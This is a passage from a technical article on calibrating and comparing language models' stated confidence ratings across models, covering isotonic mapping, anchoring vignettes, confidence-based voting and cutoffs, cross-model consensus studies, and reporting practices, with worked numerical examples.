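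Model A was slightly more accurate at 7 than at 8, probably by chance. Isotonic regression maps each rating to a value, keeping the values as close as possible to the observed accuracies without letting them fall as the rating rises. It does this by merging neighbouring levels whose accuracies are in the wrong order. Here it combines the 100 answers rated 7 or 8, of which 61 were correct, and assigns 0.61 to both levels. It uses only the order of the ratings, so relabelling a model's scale in the same order would not change the mapped values.

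The standard error shows how far an observed accuracy is likely to be from the true one:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of answers)

At 80% accuracy, the standard error of a rating's measured accuracy is 0.08 with 25 answers and 0.04 with 100, so halving it takes four times as many answers. The match between model A's 9 and model B's 7 is uncertain, because their true accuracies could easily differ by 15 points. Rare ratings require the most labelled questions. If a model gives a 6 to only 3% of its answers, collecting 25 of them takes more than 800 questions. Merging rare ratings with neighbouring ones is often more sensible.

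More flexible mappings can do worse with limited data. In Sunkavalli's study, matching each model's grades to the human grades percentile by percentile left an average error of 178 points, compared with 160 for subtracting one number from every grade. Isotonic regression has a similar weakness. If a model gives a 10 only three times and is right each time, a 10 is mapped to 1.00, but three answers are too few to justify certainty. A fair test of any mapping uses questions that were not used to fit it.

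### What the mapped values mean

Mapped values measure expected accuracy, not how certain a model was. Two models with the same accuracy at a given rating get the same mapped value, even if one was far more certain than the other. The mapping also removes any overconfidence, so a researcher studying overconfidence has to use stated probabilities instead.

Comparing models' average mapped values also adds nothing to comparing their accuracy. On the questions used to build the map, the mapped values average 0.78 for model A and 0.79 for model B, which are exactly the shares of questions they got right. Mapped values are useful for comparing particular answers, such as when two models disagree and someone has to choose which answer to use.

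### Testing a map on another task

A map from ratings to accuracy is useful for new questions only if each rating corresponds to the same accuracy on them as on the questions used to build the map. Sunkavalli's results on English essays are a reason for caution, because Qwen3 32B graded one set of essays below the human graders by 32% of the score range and another set by only 1%. A correction based on either set would have failed on the other.

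Labeling some questions from the new task can show whether the map works there. Suppose model A answers 100 law questions, rating half of its answers 10 and half 9. The map predicts that 86% will be correct. If only 70% are, the gap of 16 points is about three times its standard error of 5 points, so the map doesn't work for law. Checking each common rating separately can also reveal errors that cancel out in the total, such as when answers rated 10 are less accurate than predicted and those rated 9 are more accurate.

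Randomly splitting one question set is too easy a test of the map, because both halves have the same mix of subjects and difficulty. Building the map without one subject and then testing it on that subject better predicts how it will do on a new task. If the map fails on the new task, the labelled questions from that task can be used to start a new map.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes to compare ratings without needing correct answers. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004), people rate themselves and then use the same scale to rate the imaginary people in several vignettes. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in the vignette ratings show how people use the scale differently.

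In 2002, King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents rated their own say higher, even though Mexico had recently voted its ruling party out of office and China had no comparable elections. Respondents also rated how much say people had in short vignettes about living without clean drinking water. In the bleakest vignette, a man can't vote, believes that nobody in government cares and suffers in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. Ranking each person's own rating among their vignette ratings reversed the result, with Mexicans having more say.

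The same calculation would work for confidence ratings. Suppose two models rate three reference items and then their own answer to a question.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Own answer | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 | Between items 2 and 3 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | Above item 3 |

Both models gave their own answer an 8, but B rated it above all three items and A did not. With three items, an answer can take seven positions, from below the first item to above the third, counting ties. A position depends only on the order of one model's ratings, so relabelling either scale would leave it unchanged. Under the right assumptions, we can use the positions to compare how certain the models are, which we can't do with mapped accuracies.

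The method assumes response consistency, meaning that a rater uses the scale the same way when rating the vignettes as when rating itself. It also assumes vignette equivalence, meaning that all raters understand each vignette as describing the same level, apart from random error.

Both assumptions are hard to satisfy with language models. Ordinary quiz questions would not be equivalent, because a question that is easy for one model may be hard for another. The probability of drawing red from a bag with 70 red balls and 30 blue ones is the same for every model, but a model may not use the scale the same way for the bag as for its own answers. It could rate red 7 out of 10 and still rate its own answers 9 when it is right only 70% of the time. If every model rated the bag correctly, the reference items would reveal no differences in how the models rate their own answers.

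A description of someone else's uncertainty might come closer. For example, the prompt could describe a student who has ruled out two of four options and faintly remembers one of the remaining two, then ask how confident the student should be. Models might still rate a student differently from themselves. Steyvers and colleagues' training experiment found limited transfer between confidence tasks, which is a reason to check this.

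Default values would also cause a practical problem. If a model gives a 9 to all three items and to its own answer, the answer's position could be anywhere from level with the first item to level with the third. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, a later paper on the method, describes ways to evaluate and choose vignettes, which could help find items that models rate differently.

Nobody seems to have tried anchoring vignettes on language models' confidence ratings. Gara cites the method as a response to raters using a scale differently, but uses written definitions with worked examples instead. Sunkavalli's reference essays are the closest test so far, and that test does not depend on the hardest assumption, because the models graded the reference essays and the other essays the same way. A first experiment with confidence could use models that also state probabilities, and check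 whether answers rated at the same position relative to the reference items are about equally likely to be correct across models. Equal accuracy wouldn't prove equal certainty, but large differences would suggest that the reference items had not put the models on a common scale.

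## Decisions that use several models' ratings

Someone who asks several models the same question has to decide which answer to use and whether to trust it. Three common rules for doing this all compare confidence ratings across models.

| Rule | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Use the answer from the most confident model | A higher number means more certainty, whichever model gives it |
| Add up the votes for each answer, weighted by confidence | A rating of 8 deserves twice the weight of a 4, whichever model gives it |
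| Accept every answer rated above one cutoff | Answers above the cutoff are equally reliable in every model |

A prompt that doesn't define its numbers gives no reason to expect any of this.

### Choosing the most confident model

In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's most frequent rating was 100 and GPT-5.2's was 95. When the two models disagree and each gives its most frequent rating, the first rule always picks Gemini's answer. But GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it rated 95, while Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100, although these figures come from different questions.

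*Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) reports the same problem with token probabilities. On trivia questions, Gemma 3 1B's answers had a higher average token probability than Llama 3.2 3B's, but Gemma got 21% right, compared with 51% for Llama.

With each model's scores converted to z-scores, one model no longer won almost every time, but weak models won about as often as strong ones. In German-to-French translation, a combination of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.710 for quality, compared with 0.709 for Llama alone. Adding the much weaker FLAN-T5 Large lowered the score to 0.676.

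*RACER* (2026) describes a system in which a single model rates every candidate answer, so ratings from different models don't have to be compared. That model still has to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. In Kim and Kang's experiment, described earlier, models did this only slightly better than chance.

### Weighted votes and shared cutoffs

The voting experiment in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* found that weighting votes by confidence beat a plain majority vote, but all the votes came from one model. Even with a single model, weighting does not always improve accuracy. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), which compares models trained in three ways, it raised accuracy by 1.5 and 0.4 percentage points in two of them and lowered it by 0.8 points in the third. The third model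 used so few distinct ratings that the weights carried almost no information.

In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) tested confidence-weighted voting with three models (Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano). The models judged 1,500 claims true or false, in three runs each. A plain majority vote was right 73.4% of the time, a confidence-weighted vote 73.2%, and the best single model 74.4%. Weighting by confidence didn't help here even though the prompt included a rubric for the ratings. These models are fairly small, and newer ones might do better.

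Shared cutoffs cause problems even when models are about equally accurate. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, three small models made 2,100 marking decisions about students' mathematics, with 88% to 92% accuracy. The study looked for the cheapest cutoff at which passing low-confidence decisions to a larger model would nearly match that model's agreement with human markers. No cutoff achieved this for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the table shows the cutoff with the highest agreement.

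| Small model | Distinct ratings | AUROC | Chosen cutoff | Decisions passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 0.857 | 0.77 | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 36 | 0.757 | 0.80 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.678 | 0.99 | 13% |

The cutoffs differed this much even though the prompt defined the rating as a probability. Gemini Flash-Lite's ratings were so high and varied so little that, with a cutoff of 0.80, fewer than 2% of its decisions would have been passed on.

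Even the top rating isn't a safe cutoff to use for every model. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) reports how well models predicted their own refusals. Llama 405B was right on 76.3% of the predictions it gave the top rating of 5, a lower accuracy than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had over all its predictions.

### Does the more confident model do better?

Choosing the most confident model makes sense only if a model's confidence reflects its own chance of being right. If confidence mostly reflects how hard a question looks to any model, it can't show which model to choose. Moran and Whiting tested this on 20 models between February and April 2026.

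They used six sets of questions:

- SQuAD, which covers general knowledge, without the passages that contain the answers
- MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, without the answer options
- LegalBench, which covers contracts
- MATH, a set of competition problems that they call MathBench
- OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems
- SciCode, which covers scientific programming

Before attempting a question, each model gave a brief reason and a yes-or-no answer about whether it could solve the question without extra help. In a second version, which left out LegalBench, the researchers told the model that it had answered correctly with help and asked whether it could have done so without it.

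The models' replies were compared using the tetrachoric correlation, which allows for different cut-points. Suppose one model answers yes to 80 of 100 questions, and another answers yes to 30 of those 80 and no to the rest. The ordinary correlation between their replies is 0.33, but the tetrachoric correlation is 1, because a single ranking of the questions by difficulty could explain every reply.

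Moran and Whiting calculated this correlation for every pair of models and looked for factors, which are hidden quantities that could each explain many of the correlations. On SQuAD, a single factor accounted for 55% of the variation in confidence. They interpret this factor as an estimate of difficulty that the models share, with models differing mainly in their cut-points. The largest factor accounted for 48% of the variation on MMLU-Pro. On LegalBench, the largest factor accounted for 36% and a second for another 31%, so the single-factor explanation fits legal questions less well.

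SQuAD also had a second factor, at 29%, which Moran and Whiting attribute mostly to noise from models that gave nearly the same reply to every question. Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, an earlier account of the research with 19 models, supports this explanation by scrambling the questions to see what noise alone would produce. But it gives the size of the resulting factor as about 25% in the text and about 2% in a caption.

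The models' cut-points had little to do with their ability. Across the 19 models in that earlier account, average confidence on SQuAD was almost unrelated to accuracy (p = 0.5). Each model's tendency to rate high or low also carried over between tests to some extent, and the Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident.

In a direct test, Moran and Whiting recorded, for each pair of models, which was more confident on each question and which did better, counting equal results as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau-b between the two records. It is positive if the more confident model tends to do better and zero if there is no relationship.

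| Questions | Mean tau-b |
|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.037 |
| OmniMath | 0.025 |
| MathBench | 0.072 |

These values are tiny. For example, if there are no ties, and each model is more confident on half the questions and does better on half, a tau-b of 0.037 means that the more confident model does better 52% of the time.

Differences in overall accuracy explain part of even this small relationship. If a strong model answers yes more often than a weak one, the more confident model will tend to do better, even if neither can tell which questions it will get right. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every test set except MathBench.

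They also shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each confidence judgement with its result. This preserved how well each model's confidence predicted its own success, but the models in a pair no longer faced the same questions. Tau-b was higher after shuffling, except on MathBench. This is probably because confidence mostly tracks difficulty, which helps predict success when the models answer different questions but cancels out when they answer the same one.

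Mathematics was an exception. On MathBench, the relationship was concentrated in pairs where only one model had training in step-by-step reasoning. Those pairs had a median tau-b of 0.129, while other pairs showed no significant relationship. The reasoning models were often solving the problem when asked only to judge whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, but it could still help someone choose between two models' answers.

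The exception also points to a limit of the study, because models usually rate their confidence after answering, when they may have information they lacked before the attempt. Each model gave only one yes-or-no reply per question, at temperature 0, which hides how close it was to giving the other reply. The factor analysis, unlike the direct test, also assumes that hidden certainty is normally distributed, which is doubtful.

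Other studies differ on whether a model has information about its own accuracy that other models lack. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 72B, after training on the task, predicted the correctness of Llama 3 70B's answers more accurately than Llama did. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found some model-specific information, in models' internal activity rather than their written replies. The study trained classifiers to predict a model's success from its own activity or from another model's. On factual questions that only one of the two models got right, classifiers using the model's own activity predicted about 5% better. They had no advantage in mathematics. The main tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

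Putting ratings on a common scale may therefore not be enough to make the first rule work. If two models' certainty mostly reflects the same sense of difficulty, matching their cut-points would make their ratings of most questions nearly equal. The small remaining differences would be a poor guide to which model is right. In that case, it makes more sense to choose the model that has been more accurate on similar questions.

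### Using each model's record

With labelled questions, rules that use each model's record can replace all three rules. For example, models A, B and C might each answer the same 200 yes-or-no questions and rate their confidence on an undefined 1–10 scale.

| Model | Rating | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 91 | 91% |
| A | 9 | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| A | 8 | 40 | 24 | 60% |
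| B | 8 | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| B | 7 | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| B | 6 | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| C | 9 | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| C | 8 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| C | 7 | 60 | 33 | 55% |

**Cutoffs at equal error rates.** Suppose at most 10% of the accepted answers may be wrong. The next table compares a shared cutoff of 8 with the lowest cutoff that keeps each model within this limit.

| Model | Accepted at 8 or above | Wrong | Own cutoff | Accepted | Wrong |
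|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 22% | 10 | 50% | 9% |
| B | 40% | 5% | 7 | 70% | 9% |
| C | 70% | 24% | 9 | 20% | 10% |

The shared cutoff accepts every answer from A but rejects most of B's, although B is the most accurate model. With separate cutoffs, the error rates are nearly equal. They can't match exactly because each model uses only three ratings.

These error rates are also uncertain. A had 9 errors in 100 accepted answers, so its true error rate could be as high as about 15% (one-sided 95% limit). For C, with 4 errors in 40, the limit is about 21%. A high AUROC doesn't remove this uncertainty, because a signal that ranks errors well doesn't guarantee any particular error rate among the accepted answers (*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, 2026).

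*LEC* (2025) describes a way to choose a cutoff that keeps the probability that an accepted answer is wrong below a target. The method can also set cutoffs for two models together, so that questions the first is unsure about go to the second. This helps when the first model's scores are too close together to meet a strict target.

**Votes weighted by accuracy at each rating.** Suppose that A and C answer yes to a new question, with ratings of 9 and 8, and B answers no with a rating of 8. If p is a model's accuracy, its vote can have the weight

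weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that these weights give the fewest errors if the models' mistakes are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The paper's formula uses each model's overall accuracy. Using the accuracy at each rating instead gives a model's vote more weight when it reports a rating at which its answers have been reliable.

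| Rule | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rating | 9 | 8 | Yes |
| Plain vote | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Weighted by rating | 17 | 8 | Yes |
| Weighted by overall accuracy | 2.12 | 1.48 | Yes |
| Weighted by accuracy at the rating given | 1.69 | 2.94 | No |

Only the last rule uses each model's accuracy at the rating it gave. B is right 95% of the time when it gives an 8, while A is right 70% of the time when it gives a 9, and C is right 70% of the time when it gives an 8. If the models' errors are independent, the probability that the answer is no is about 78%.

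A rating with few labelled answers can get an extreme weight. If it has only three and all are correct, its weight would be infinite. Adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong one lowers its estimated accuracy from 100% to a more reasonable 80%.

Stan and Napoletano weighted votes by measured reliability and got 75.1% of answers right, more than with a plain vote, a confidence-weighted vote or the best single model. The gain over a plain vote was 1.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 2.4), and about 25 labelled questions were enough to get most of the benefit. Their three models' overall reliabilities were about 0.74, 0.68 and 0.68, so a simple weighting by these figures would never overturn a two-to-one majority. Their method can overturn one because it also counts the positions each model takes during a discussion and can exaggerate the differences in reliability.

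Models often make the same mistakes, which makes any combined probability too high. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) describes a method that estimates vote weights without labelled questions. Weighting raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, to 76.9%, but the average combined confidence was 99.1%. Using such a number as a probability requires checking it against labelled questions first.

### Consensus between models

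When there are no labelled questions, agreement between models can help identify doubtful answers. One kind of agreement uses their confidence judgements. Moran and Whiting asked one fairly typical model per test set, or two for SQuAD, the same confidence question 20 times and measured how well its share of yes replies predicted its own success. They compared this with the average of single replies from all the models. The table gives the AUROC for each.

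| Questions | Model | Its own judgement | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| LegalBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| MathBench | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| OmniMath | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

The consensus predicted a model's success better than the model's own judgement in six of the seven cases and about equally well in the other. This might not hold for a model much stronger than the rest, because the researchers chose models with near-average accuracy and confidence.

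The consensus is probably most useful for very easy and very hard questions. On SQuAD, the correlation between the shared confidence factor and a similar factor for performance was 0.59. It fell to 0.23 among questions where the models differed in both confidence and correctness.

Ratings on an undefined scale can produce a similar consensus. An analyst can convert each model's ratings to percentile ranks and average the ranks for each question. The average can help identify which questions to recheck, but not which model to believe.

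The other kind of consensus uses the answers themselves. In Soiffer and colleagues' tests, agreement in meaning between small models' answers was better than token probability for deciding when to use a larger model in reading comprehension, summarisation and French-to-English translation. It was slightly worse on trivia questions, where weaker models often gave different short answers.

Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In Stan and Napoletano's data, unanimous votes were wrong 18% of the time. Agreement between repeated answers from one model can also be misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that its correlation with correctness never exceeded 0.6. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* still recommends it over stated confidence, although it takes about ten times as much computation.

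*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) proposes a check that takes less work. A second model reads the first model's answer, and a program uses the second model's token probabilities to measure how improbable the answer's words are. This needs no labelled questions or new answers, but it requires access to those probabilities.

### What to report

Other researchers can interpret a set of ratings only if they know how it was produced. A report should include:

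- **The exact prompt.** Stated confidence depends on how the prompt asks for it. The report should also say whether the model gave the rating with its answer or in a separate request.
- **The scale.** This includes its range, which direction means more confidence, and any labels or definitions.
- **The model version.** The date, temperature and reasoning effort also matter, because a model can use the scale differently after an update or at another setting.
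- **The distribution of ratings.** A table for each model should give the number of answers at each rating and how many were correct.
- **The treatment of ties.** In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, changing how a curve handled tied ratings moved one method from first place to last.
- **Missing replies.** The report should give the share of missing or unreadable ratings for each model, separately for correct and wrong answers, and explain how the analysis handled them.
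- **The source of any cutoff or weight.** Results look better than they should if the same questions both set a cutoff and test it.

The wording of conclusions also matters. In the table below, the first four rows use the worked case with models A, B and C, and the last two use invented results.

| The data support | The data do not support |
|---|---|
| "A gave a 10 to half its answers, and B never gave one." | "A was more confident than B." |
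| "B was right on 95% of the answers it rated 8." | "B was 95% certain when it gave an 8." |
| "With cutoffs of 10 for A and 7 for B, about 9% of each model's accepted answers were wrong." | "A 10 from A means the same as a 7 from B." |
| "C was right more often at 9 than at 8." | "C was one-eighth more certain at 9 than at 8." |
| "With a document, A's rating rose on 40 questions and fell on 12." | "The document raised A's confidence by 8%." |
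| "A's ratings had a higher AUROC than B's on these questions." | "A has better self-knowledge than B." |
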